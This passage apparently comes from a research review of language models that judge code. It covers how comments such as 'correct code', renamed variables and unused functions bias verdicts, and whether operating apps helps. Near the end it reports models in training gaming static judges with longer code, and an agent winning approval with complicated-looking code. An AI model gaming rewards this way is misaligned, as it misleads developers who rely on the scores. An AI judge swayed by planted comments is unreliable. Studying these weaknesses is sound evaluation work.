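Misleading comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In Java, they cut its acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 points. Across all judges and languages, they moved accuracy by 15.3 points on average. The "correct code" comment made judges more lenient and affected some of them more than misleading comments did. It moved the larger Llama model's accuracy by 24.7 points on average, compared with 19.1 for misleading comments. A comment suggesting that a beginner wrote the code made judges stricter in 95% of cases, but only by about 6 points. Praise for the author had much less effect, and a single unused function had no consistent effect. Larger models were not reliably steadier, since misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini.

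Most of these comments changed how strict GPT-4o was more than how well it could tell good programs from bad. In the table, the gap between the two acceptance rates starts at 48 points and stays between 43 and 51. Greater leniency can help a judge that is too strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted only 64.2% of correct Python programs. The "correct code" comment raised this to 82.8%, and raised average accuracy on correct and faulty programs from 72.5% to 74.1%. The comment is still not evidence of correctness, because anyone can add it to a faulty program.

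More surprisingly, giving variables random names, such as "zhVMfD" for a running total, raised acceptance in 80% of cases. When Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names for Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of two or more letters made it more lenient than the original names did, and longer names had a stronger effect. They suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Faults may also be harder to find in code with meaningless names. This would fit GPT-4o's results, since renaming raised its acceptance of faulty Python programs more than its acceptance of correct ones. But it doesn't explain why one-letter names made Gemini stricter.

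Adding more unused code also made Gemini more lenient. Eight unused functions made Python programs more than five times as long and raised the share of faulty programs Gemini accepted from 37% to 53%.

Moon and colleagues then told Gemini to write test cases and assess each program against them. This reduced the average effect of the alterations from 8.4 points to 4.1 on faulty programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. It helped most with misleading comments. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points. The new instructions also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mostly because it rejected more correct code.

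### Notes attached to untouched code

Judges also respond to what their instructions say about a program. *Bias in the Loop*, an audit from April 2026, left the code unchanged and added notes about it. One note said that the first of two answers "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second was hesitant. Others said that the first was a refined revision, came from a well-known model or was popular with developers. The audit tested eleven such notes, along with the order of the answers, as possible sources of bias.

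The audit used 5,352 pairs in which tests had already shown which answer was right. In 2,103 of them, the judges compared two newly written programs. The rest involved repaired programs or test cases. The three judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model of unspecified version.

The note about tone almost completely determined Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices between newly written programs. With the note, the judge chose the first program 92.6% of the time when that program was right and 91.6% of the time when it was wrong. Without any note, the figures were 61.0% and 55.7%, so its choices already depended little on which program was right.

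The GPT model was much more accurate, but notes still affected it. When the right program came first, the model chose it 80.0% of the time without a note, 89.2% when a note called that program refined, and 70.0% when a note called it long and detailed. To save money, the audit never put the wrong program first for this judge. The rise to 89.2% could therefore mean that the judge became more accurate or only that it became more inclined to choose the first program, though nothing in the note helps to check the code.

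Notes mattered most when the choice was hard for the judge. On easy repairs, the GPT model was right 96% to 98% of the time whichever note it received. On hard ones, its accuracy ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the note, compared with 66% without one. This fits the argument that judges rely on superficial evidence when they can't tell whether a program works.

All three judges were less likely to choose the first answer when a note said it had "rich formatting and engaging trivia", which is evidence against a general preference for visual appeal. For test cases, the note cut the GPT model's accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. But the judges only read about the formatting, and they might have reacted differently to a real interface.

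These notes are also a less clear-cut test than comments in the code, because the judge's instructions presented them as facts. A reviewer who is told that one program is a corrected version of another has some reason to expect the corrected one to work better. A comment inside a program deserves less trust because it comes from whoever wrote the program.

Some verdicts would have changed even without a note. When the audit repeated the same question without one, the GPT model gave the same verdict on 85% of pairs of newly written programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on only 59%. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in just 44% of cases, and its accuracy figures leave out the rest. Repeating a question also can't reveal a bias. On test cases, for example, the note about formatting made the GPT model more consistent but less accurate.

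### Whether newer judges are steadier

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with the leading judges of late 2026. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of automated code reviewers, cites evidence that reasoning models judge code better than other models, but that the wording of a prompt can still change verdicts.

Related tests suggest that a more capable model is not always steadier when code is rewritten without changing what it does. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models could work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 76% when the researchers renamed variables or made other changes that left the programs' behaviour intact. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original programs and was much less affected by the changes. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating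 Code Agents* (2026) found that coding agents were sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and that which model was steadiest could depend on the agent software used. Neither study tested models as judges of code, and GPT-5.2 already has successors.

### Three cases of leniency

In September 2026, Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argued that judges reward tidy code and overlook faults that appear only when it runs. The evidence comes from systems that improve themselves by having one model rewrite instructions and another grade the results. One judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Three cases support the claim of leniency:

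- A server program kept claiming memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge praised its conventional names and gave it 4 for robustness. A human expert gave it 1.
- Part of a user interface never closed its event subscriptions, so old code went on reacting to events after the component had gone. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.
- A utility library contained credentials for a live system and silently discarded errors. The judge gave it 4 and approved of the error handling as "defensive". Wahi reports no human score.

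These mistakes are serious, but three selected examples, only two of them with human scores, can't show how often judges make them. The examples also don't show that tidy names caused the high marks, because nobody rated the same code with worse names. The judge may have just missed the memory leak. In the library example, however, the judge noticed the code that hid errors and mistook it for a strength.

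The wider figures are hard to interpret too. An early version of the judge had an average error of 0.96 points, slightly worse than the 0.92 that would have come from giving every directory a 3. The judge's scores may have been too high or erratic. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores had scored the rest.

Telling the judge to be less lenient didn't help. Its scores matched the reference scores on 25 directories before the change and 24 after it. Later, Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score rather than after, and exact matches rose from 23 to 28. That result comes from a single run with models from one family.

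*Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on whether models had correctly reorganised existing code. The judges again tended to be lenient, accepting too many of the changes.

### Rejecting code that works

There is more evidence of the opposite mistake, rejecting correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty Python programs from three benchmarks and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Asking for more made GPT-4o much stricter. On the MBPP benchmark, it rejected 35.9% of the supposedly correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 87.9% when it also had to explain and fix any fault.

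The model claimed a logic error in nearly half of the wrongful rejections (48.2%) and invented a requirement in another 14.1%. Complaints about style were rare, so untidy code can't explain most of these rejections.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the benchmarks. MBPP's supplied tests had never run, and its 533 pairs covered only 91 tasks, so one wrong label could count many times. Some programs labelled correct were faulty. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. If a judge correctly rejected this program, the benchmark would count the rejection as an error.

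| Share of correct programs that judges rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, five models (averages calculated by Farrag) | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after an audit with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after checking disputed programs against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same scoring, so the large fall between them comes from the newer models or from other differences in how the two studies ran the models. Most of the further fall comes from better labels, although the audited results also include Java programs. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that judges had rejected. Still, many of the faults that judges were thought to have imagined were real. The search confirmed 39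 more faulty programs, and at least one judge had already identified the fault in 29 of them.

On the corrected labels, the newer judges accepted only about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt. But even a low rate of false rejection matters when most programs work. Farrag calculates that if 10 programs in 100 were faulty, judges using the fullest prompt would reject nearly all 10 along with about five correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be wrong.

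Models also differ widely in how often they reject correct programs. With the fullest prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. An agent running GPT-6.2 Astra could run code but still rejected 26 of 143 correct programs (18.2%). When it ran code, it almost always ran its own rewritten version instead of the program under review.

The same model can be lenient in one study and strict in another. In the four languages for which Moon and colleagues published the fullest results, GPT-4o accepted between 37% and 43% of faulty contest programs. When Jin and Chen asked it for just a verdict on programs from HumanEval, one of their benchmarks, it accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs and rejected 26.2% of those labelled correct. The HumanEval faults were deliberate alterations to working programs, which may be easier to spot than mistakes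 that a contestant failed to notice. The two studies also gave the model different instructions. Any claim that judges are too lenient or too strict therefore needs to specify the task and the prompt.

The origin of the code may also matter. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that all its judges underrated the correctness of human-written code, but not of model-written code. The judges wrongly rejected some code because they misread a statement or objected to things unrelated to correctness.

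### The missing comparison with people

No published experiment appears to have shown human reviewers the same programs with and without these alterations, so we can't tell whether the judges have picked up a human weakness or are making a mistake of their own.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional developers found faults faster when names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) discusses an experiment which found that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. People would therefore probably struggle with both misleading comments and random names. But these results don't predict a reviewer's verdict, because slower reading could lead the reviewer either to reject a program or to give up and approve it.

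People also respond to information about who wrote the code. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which both men and women were harsher on changes that appeared to come from a woman. Participants also admitted a bias about computer-generated code, although people had actually written the code they saw. This resembles the judges' response to comments about beginners, but it doesn't show whether the words "correct code" would make a human reviewer more likely to accept a faulty program.

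Researchers could test whether people share GPT-4o's bias by showing developers the programs from Moon and colleagues' experiment and asking for the same verdicts, without letting them run the code. If the "correct code" comment led developers to accept as many extra faulty programs as GPT-4o did, GPT-4o's verdicts on those programs would be wrong but would still predict human reviewers' decisions. If developers ignored the comment, the bias would be specific to the AI judge.

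If people reacted as strongly as GPT-4o did to misleading comments in correct Python programs, the experiment could detect the effect with about 66 independent verdicts on programs with the comments and 66 on programs without them, given the same error rates as in the earlier calculation of votes. Detecting the smaller effect of "correct code" on faulty programs would require about 350 of each.

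## Whether judges do better when they see and operate the program

A judge that opens the budgeting app, adds an expense and reloads the page can see whether the Save button works, regardless of whether a comment in the program says "correct code". If judges favour good-looking programs mainly because they lack this kind of evidence, letting them see and operate the programs should bring their verdicts closer to people's. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2025, and Chi and colleagues tested it with newer models a year later. Operating the programs helped the newer judges find faults, but it helped them less in predicting votes.

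### Which human verdicts the judges had to match

The two studies measured judges against different human verdicts. Chi and colleagues used votes from visitors to Code Arena. Li and colleagues began with votes from WebDev Arena, but two experts who tried 100 pairs of apps agreed with those votes only 53.0% of the time with ties included, and 77.4% without them. The "both bad" button may explain some of the disagreement, because a voter can dislike both apps even when one is clearly better.

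They therefore replaced the votes with new labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each request, because writing one by hand took about 20 minutes. The rubrics had 30 yes-or-no items on average, covering the app's purpose, what should appear on the page and what should happen when someone uses it. Annotators agreed on 90.0% of 50 trial pairs with these rubrics, almost as often as with handwritten ones, compared with 65.0% without a rubric. Two annotators then labelled the final 654 pairs and agreed on 89.7% of a sample.

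Both annotators co-wrote the study. Their guidelines put working functions before looks unless the request emphasised design, and used looks to decide when both apps worked well. Under these rules, an app with a grey table that saves expenses ranks above one with a ring chart that loses them. The labels can therefore be used to test how well a judge follows a function-first standard, but they don't show which app people would choose without these guidelines.

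The developers of the Qwen models used rubrics for a similar reason. They report in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that rubrics made human raters more consistent and curbed their tendency to prefer "visually impressive but functionally incorrect outputs". This is unusually direct support for the view that people favour polish, but the developers don't report how often raters did so or whether the raters had noticed the faults.

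The Code Arena votes are closer to what people choose without guidance. In Chi and colleagues' data, the median time between the models finishing and the vote was 188 seconds, whereas most users in *BigCodeArena*'s recorded sessions stopped within 30 seconds. Voters may have spent some of that time reading the models' messages or doing something else, but most had time to add an expense and reload the page, whether or not they thought of it.

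### Reading the code and seeing the opening page

Li and colleagues had 17 models compare the 654 pairs. The best, GPT-4.1, matched the labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people.

Ties explain much of GPT-4.1's disagreement with the annotators. On the 545 pairs with a winner, it matched the label 83.5% of the time. Combined with its agreement rate across all 654 pairs, this implies that it recognised only 5 of the 109 ties, so 104 of its 194 disagreements were on pairs that the annotators had called equal. Ties were rare under the scoring, which gave each app between 13 and 65 points and counted two apps as tied only if their totals were no more than one point apart. Over half of the disagreements are therefore about how different two apps must be before one counts as better, and they provide little evidence on whether the judge gives too much weight to appearance.

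The researchers also tested five models that can read images, giving them only the code, only a screenshot of the opening page, or both.

| Judge | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

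These 2025 judges did 7.8 points worse on average without the code, but only 1.3 points worse without the screenshot, so they relied more on the code than on how the apps looked in the screenshot. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested judges that saw only screenshots from the same benchmark, and agreement was low for all of them, including a model built to imitate human users. The paper suggests that some preferences depend on how well an app performs its task, which a screenshot can't fully show.

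The comparison doesn't prove that judges ignored looks, because a web app's code specifies its colours, fonts and spacing, and a judge can reward a design from the code alone. The labels also give priority to function, which favours judges that pay attention to the code.

Judges who saw only a screenshot of the opening page matched about 60% of the labels, and judges with both kinds of evidence matched about 68%. Always giving the most common verdict would match 42%, so the screenshot alone provided roughly two thirds of the improvement over that baseline, probably because models that design better pages also tend to write better programs.

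When judges scored each app separately instead of comparing two, three of the five agreed with the labels slightly more often without the screenshot. The largest difference was 2.6 percentage points, or 17 pairs. Good-looking pages may have distracted these judges, but the differences are too small and inconsistent to show that they did.

A judge can also be much better at ranking models than at choosing between individual apps. *The Verification Horizon* describes judges that checked code and screenshots against a rubric, using 671 requests and apps from eight models. One judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 36% of individual comparisons. Another judge had a lower rank correlation, 0.81, but agreed with people more often, on 40% to 41% of comparisons. Ties probably help explain why agreement was below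 half for both judges. Averaging over hundreds of apps cancels out many of a judge's mistakes, so an accurate ranking of models is weak evidence that the judge would choose the better of two apps.

### Code readers miss faults and agents invent them

To see where judges go wrong, Li and colleagues also tested them on single features. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five tasks for each of 105 requests, such as clicking a "Market" tab to see a list of cryptocurrencies. When the researchers tried each of the 502 tasks in a running app, 279 worked and 223 failed. In 36% of the failures, a control was present but did nothing, like the faulty Save button. In another 31%, something the task required was missing.

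GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 read the code and predicted whether each task would work. UI-TARS-1.5, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, tried the tasks on the screen. The error rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Evidence | Broken features accepted | Working features rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 43% | 10% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 51% | 6% | 73.7% |
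| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operating the app | 19% | 30% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent had the same accuracy but made opposite mistakes. A model that reads code can find the function meant to save an expense but may wrongly assume that it works. An agent can see that the expense wasn't saved, but it may mistake its own errors for faults in the app. In one case, UI-TARS missed a "regenerate" button in a screenshot and reported that the task was impossible.

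In a conflict pair, accepting a dead Save button helps the attractive app that contains it. Rejecting working features can hurt either app, and will hurt most where the controls are hard for an agent to use, so an agent could mark down a sophisticated app that people can operate easily.

Judges sometimes make mistakes even when they have the evidence they need. One rubric required a row where users could rate a "Demonstration", and the app had an equivalent row called "Presentation". People accepted it, but a language model and an agent rejected it because the word was different.

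The agent did no better when it graded whole apps. It matched the labels on 60.6% of the 654 pairs, about ten points below GPT-4.1's best result. That comparison is a little unfair, because the agent graded each app separately and GPT-4.1 saw both together. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 still did better than the agent when they graded apps separately with a rubric, matching 65.0% and 66.3% of the labels.

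Combining the two kinds of judge helped slightly. For features that require interaction, the researchers counted an item as met if either the code reader or the agent accepted it. Agreement rose to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. But under this rule, the agent can correct only the code reader's mistaken rejections. If the code reader approves a Save button that doesn't work, the agent can't overrule it. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how much judges would improve if they could learn about faults they had missed.

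Reading code is a particularly poor way to find faults that depend on timing or movement. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Super Mario that first scored highly because it seemed to have all the expected mechanics. When an agent played the game, the recording showed that the character's jump was too short to cross a gap.

### Three ways of operating an app

Chi and colleagues compared three ways of collecting such recordings, each limited to 30 actions per app. The first and cheapest is a script that clicks visible controls at random, types stock phrases and occasionally scrolls. In the second, a model reads the code, looks at the opening page and plans every action in advance. In the third, a computer-use agent chooses each action from a new screenshot and never sees the code. The second and third methods both used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively cheap model.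 Games paused while the model was processing, so that slow reactions would not count against it.

Planning clicks in advance is risky if an app behaves unexpectedly. For example, if the budgeting app opens a welcome message that covers the Add button, the step-by-step agent can close the message and carry on, but the planned clicks may all land in the wrong place.

A judge then received the request, both apps' code and both recordings. It saw each of the 6,858 pairs in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with voters 65.6% of the time when it saw only code and 69.1% when it also saw step-by-step recordings. For GPT-5.6 Luna, no kind of evidence made a statistically detectable difference. The researchers suggest that Luna is optimised for code and uses pictures poorly, since its results fell when they added even one screenshot. *BigCodeArena* also found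 that most judges agreed with people more often when they could see the results of running the code.

The researchers also trained reward models on Code Arena votes. On 3,327 pairs of games, adding step-by-step recordings to the code raised agreement from 68.8% to 70.2% for the smallest model, from 68.6% to 70.2% for the middle one, and from 69.8% to 71.4% for the largest. These gains are small, at about 1.5 points, but they held when the researchers repeated the training five or ten times.

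Reward models predicted votes better when the program was operated better. In a test without code, they agreed with voters on 68.0% of pairs using random clicking, 69.0% using advance planning and 70.1% using step-by-step recordings. Each figure comes from one selected model, so the differences are less certain than the averages for games. In another test, replacing the recordings with ones from a weaker agent reduced agreement by about three percentage points.

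Interaction helped most with simulations and games, where agreement was on average 2.8 and 1.7 points higher, respectively, than with code and a screenshot. The researchers made 28 comparisons, covering seven kinds of app and four judging set-ups. Step-by-step recordings did detectably better in 14 and detectably worse in one, and there was no detectable difference in the other 13.

Recordings also give judges more evidence about looks, since they show animations, menus and pages that the opening screenshot leaves out. Better agreement with voters may therefore not mean that the judges found faults that had swayed the vote. When the researchers gave a reward model for games progressively longer recordings without code, agreement rose from 64.4% with the first frame to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26, so most of the gain came from a very short look at the game. Those frames might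 show whether the game responds to a key press, or just how attractive it is in motion.

Written descriptions of the agent's actions and reasoning made almost no difference. Adding them to the code left agreement at about 68.6%, while adding the video instead raised it to 70.2%. The video may still have helped mainly by revealing faults, such as a button that did nothing, because the descriptions may have recorded faults poorly. The agent wrote only a sentence about each action, often to explain what it was about to try.

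### Finding and repairing broken requirements

Correctness is a clearer test because judges do not have to guess what voters like. Chi and colleagues collected 222 versions of games from sessions in which users repeatedly asked models for changes. Human checkers had found 323 requirements broken and 89 working. The judges received the list of requirements and labelled each one working, broken or unverifiable.

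GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models tested, identified 71.1% of the broken requirements when it could operate the game and read its code, compared with 63.0% when it could only read the code, a difference of about 26 faults. It recognised working requirements about equally well either way (92.1% and 91.0%). The study's headline figure, which rose from 77.0% to 81.6%, weights the rates for broken and working requirements equally, although far more requirements were broken.

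Sol rarely mistook working features for broken ones, whereas UI-TARS had rejected 30% of them a year earlier. The tasks differed and Sol could also read the code, but the comparison suggests that clumsy operation has become a smaller problem. Missed faults are still a large problem. Even with a list of what to check, Sol missed almost three in ten broken requirements. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna missed 32.0% and 34.8% when they operated the games. Without a list, judges with either kind of evidence had difficulty finding broken requirements.

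A voter has no list of requirements either. The owner of the budgeting app, or an agent told only to explore it, might not think to test whether entries survive a reload. The results for listed requirements therefore show what a judge can verify once someone has thought of what to test.

Playing the games also helped a model fix them. Luna tried to repair the broken requirements and checked its own work over five rounds. It repaired 75.5% of them when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only read the code. Sol judged which repairs had succeeded, so the true rates may be lower if it missed faults. The advantage persisted when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone, so Sol was probably not just favouring the method it used itself. Luna's own reports of success were also closer to Sol's verdicts when Luna had played the games.

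### Training a model on recordings

The same researchers tested whether judging apps from recordings could help a model learn to write better ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each request several times and training encourages the kinds of attempt that score well. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B was scored by a reward model that read only code, and another by a reward model that saw only recordings. Both reward models had learned from human votes. To save time and money, the researchers used random clicking to operate the apps. This works badly for games, so the 14,000 training requests included none.

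As expected, each copy did better on the reward used to train it. The copy trained on recordings also did better on other measures. It wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its apps built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the copy trained on code scores. Both had received fixed penalties for apps that failed to build or appear. Reward models that read code may give longer programs higher scores, which would let a model raise its score by writing more. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same problem with judges that read code.

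The copy trained on recordings also improved its win rate by 6.7 points over the original model, which Chi and colleagues estimate would add more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard. The win rate counts only apps that built and displayed correctly. Because the comparison is with the original model, it does not measure the advantage of recordings over code scores. An automated judge with a rubric, calibrated to Arena's data, chose the winners.

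The experiment used one training run for each reward, so chance could account for some of the difference. It also doesn't show that the model learned to make reliable apps. A script taking 30 random actions is unlikely to enter an expense, save it, reload the page and look for it again, so the ring-chart app could lose every entry and still receive a high score.

### What the filters removed

Both studies removed many apps that did not work at all. Li and colleagues started with 2,460 suitable pairs. They discarded 747 (30%) because at least one app returned an error, showed a blank page or otherwise failed to deploy, and removed a few more during labelling. Some of these apps may have worked for the original voters, since the researchers' set-up did not support unusual software packages. Chi and colleagues included a voted pair only if both apps had built successfully.

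An app that shows a blank page has no visual appeal for someone who opens it, but its code may still describe soft colours, rounded cards and a ring chart. A judge that reads only the code may give credit for that design. Such apps create the starkest conflict pairs for this judge, and opening the apps would settle most of those pairs immediately. As Epoch AI points out, WebDev Arena did show voters apps with errors, so the filters removed choices that people faced.

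The benefit of operating programs may therefore be larger in unfiltered votes. Suppose one pair in ten contains an app that doesn't open, and opening both apps raises a judge's agreement on these pairs from 60% to 95%. If agreement on the other pairs rises by 3.5 points, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash, the overall gain is 6.7 points (0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 35).

The filters are practical because a script can detect, at almost no cost, that an app won't build, so a computer-use agent isn't needed. The training experiment used a script this way to impose its penalties. But the filters limit what can be learned about whether judges prefer looks to function, because they make it impossible to tell how often a judge would choose an elegant program that never runs.

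A more important gap is that neither study reports how many apps opened normally and then failed at something basic, or how judges treated them. The polished Sudoku app that crashed when a game began is an example, and such an app would pass the filters. The votes and the verified requirements in Chi and colleagues' data cover different apps, so they can't show whether a judge that finds the broken Save button switches to the grey table.

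Li and colleagues also removed requests that did not clearly call for several interactions. Along with checks for safety and clarity, this reduced 6,730 requests to 2,460. A request needed a score of at least 8 out of 10 to stay in, and their filtering instructions included a request for an "incredibly beautiful design" as an example that should score 3. Function therefore mattered a lot in the remaining requests. Judges might depend much more on a screenshot when someone asks for a striking page to advertise a perfume.

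### Missing evidence or different taste

Judges could never have predicted 100% of the votes, so the seemingly small improvement is better measured against the accuracy of human experts. The experts in the first study matched 77.4% of WebDev Arena's votes, excluding ties, and the two experts in *BigCodeArena* matched 80.4% and 86.0% of that site's votes. If Code Arena's voters are about as predictable, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash with code alone and a human expert is between 12 and 20 points. Recordings closed 3.5 points of that gap, which is between a sixth and a third of it. They closed none of the gap for Luna. These comparisons are rough because the sites, apps and voters differ.

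Missing evidence could explain more of the gap than the 3.5 points that one judge gained from one imperfect set of recordings. An agent that takes 30 actions does not provide all the evidence a person would have, and Sol overlooked many faults even with a checklist. Agreement also rose when the recordings came from better agents, so a better agent might close more of the gap.

There is some evidence against the explanation that voters and ordinary judges have different tastes. If voters shared a liking for polish that ordinary judges lacked, a reward model could learn it from their votes. Chi and colleagues trained one on 20,160 votes, yet it agreed with later voters only about 70% of the time, hardly more than Gemini 3 Flash did with recordings. A larger model or more votes might reveal subtler preferences, and tastes may have changed as the apps improved, but a strong, simple preference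 for good-looking apps should have been easy to learn. However, Gemini may already have shared that preference, in which case training would add little and the agreement rate would not reveal the preference.

Voters' disagreements with one another probably explain much of the remaining disagreement between judges and voters. If voters split 60 to 40 on half of all pairs and 90 to 10 on the rest, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random voter only 75% of the time, even with perfect evidence. Many real pairs may be split 60 to 40 or closer, since *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found frequent near-ties between models on *BigCodeArena*, even though voters there could run the programs. WebCraftBench's higher agreement with people, 85.3%, was measured against corrected votes, which may contain less of this disagreement.

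The function-first labels reduce the influence of individual taste, so missing evidence should matter more there. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1's verdicts differed from the labels on 16.5% of pairs, while annotators using rubrics disagreed with each other on only about 5%. GPT-4.1 accepted 43% of broken features, which could account for many of the extra disagreements. The judges were also asked to score code quality (three of their 13 scores), which the annotators' guidelines did not mention. This difference probably mattered little, because GPT-4.1 did almost as well when asked for a verdict without any criteria (68.7%).

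Finding more faults does not necessarily make a judge agree more with voters. Luna identified more broken requirements when it could operate games than when it only read their code, but recordings did not help it predict votes. Luna may have used the recordings badly when comparing two apps, or voters may have missed or forgiven many of the faults. If voters did miss or forgive them, their votes are a poor test of whether a judge can recognise working software.

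## What follows for leaderboards and for training models

*The Verification Horizon* found that an automated judge can rank models well and still often choose the wrong program. So a judge may be unreliable on individual programs even when, as its supporters often point out, its ranking of models resembles a human leaderboard.

### Right order, wrong verdicts

Suppose people prefer model A's app to model B's on 60% of requests, and a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, whichever app they prefer. The judge then picks A's app 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over 100 requests, A comes out ahead only about 75% of the time. Over 1,825 requests, A comes out ahead more than 99.9% of the time, even though the judge still disagrees with people on 30% of pairs.

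*ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team, has 1,825 tasks, including games, web apps and simulations. It runs each program, takes three screenshots during the run, and gives them to a judge with the request, the code and a ten-item checklist. Five items mainly concern what a user sees, and the other five concern the code.

The benchmark's ranking of models matched WebDev Arena's by 94.4%, on a measure called the normalised footrule:

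match = 1 − (sum of differences in rank) / (largest possible sum)

With 12 models, the largest possible sum is 72. Swapping two pairs of neighbouring models would give a sum of 4 and a match of 94.4%. A random order would score about 34% on average, so the match percentage can't be read like an agreement rate, where guessing scores 50%.

To test the judge on single programs, engineers with front-end experience rated the work of six models on 280 tasks. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 90.95% of pairs in the same order as the engineers did. The 94.4% figure measures agreement with the WebDev Arena ranking, which is based on visitors' votes rather than engineers' ratings. A judge that agrees with engineers on 91% of pairs may predict visitors' votes much less accurately, as the experts in Li and colleagues' study did.

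A judge's ranking of models is a poor guide to how reliable its single verdicts are. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a weaker judge than Gemini, agreed with the engineers on only 71.34% of pairs, but its ranking of the 24 models that both judges graded has a correlation of 0.97 with Gemini's, calculated from the published averages. Near the top, the judges disagreed most about Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which the Gemini judge ranked first and the Qwen judge ranked fourth.

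Averaging cancels errors only when they fall in both directions, so it can't correct a judge that always prefers the ring chart, however many apps are graded. The judge's leaderboard may still look right, because models that make better-looking apps usually make better-working ones too. In *ArtifactsBench*, models' scores for appearance and code rose together, although one judge gave both scores and one may have influenced the other. WebCraftBench found a similar relationship between looks and usability. A judge's ranking could therefore closely match a leaderboard even if the judge is strongly biased towards looks.

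Even a mismatch between automated and human rankings is hard to interpret. *ArtifactsBench* ranked OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than voters did and attributed this to robust, extensible code that voters could not easily assess. That is plausible, but a judge that overrated tidy code would produce the same result.

### When the score becomes a target

A judge's small bias can do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because a leaderboard grades programs that already exist, while training changes the programs a model writes. Suppose a judge gives one point for each working feature and a tenth of a point for each animation. If one app has three more working features and the other has five more animations, the first still wins by 2.5 points, so the bias toward animation doesn't change the ranking. But a model in training can gain four points by adding 40 animations and only one by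 repairing the Save button, so adding animations becomes the easiest way to earn a high score.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) demonstrates the effect on a very small scale. The programs were short sequences of arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". The judge learned from 1,000 examples for each task and scored programs by their length and the steps they contained, without running them. On the measure of soundness used, a judge that ran the programs would always score 1. The learned judge scored 0.64 when it chose from 16 candidates, 0.40 with 128 and 0.13 with 2,048. These results show that a judge can seem adequate when it has few programs to choose from and become nearly useless when it has many. They don't predict how quickly a language model would fail, because a language model is a far better judge than this one.

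*The Verification Horizon*, by the developers of the Qwen models, reports the same problem with real web pages. It compares three judges used to reward a model learning to write web pages. Two of the judges were static, meaning they never operated the page. Under these judges, the model learned to write longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, because extra code raised its score. This fits Moon and colleagues' finding that unused functions made Gemini grade more leniently.

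The third judge scored recorded behaviour. A model planned a series of clicks and keystrokes, a server carried them out in a browser, and the judge compared frames from the recording with a checklist. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the trained model scored higher on test tasks. The judge still received the source code, but the recordings seem to have made extra code less persuasive. Chi and colleagues, who also trained a model on recordings, got shorter programs.

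The same developers also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then trained a model on the chosen attempts. The model's score on their human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. They did not report results for a model trained on a static judge's choices, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the recordings.

Language models that judge agents have a similar weakness. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to get its judge's approval with complicated-looking code, and that adding a style check stopped this.

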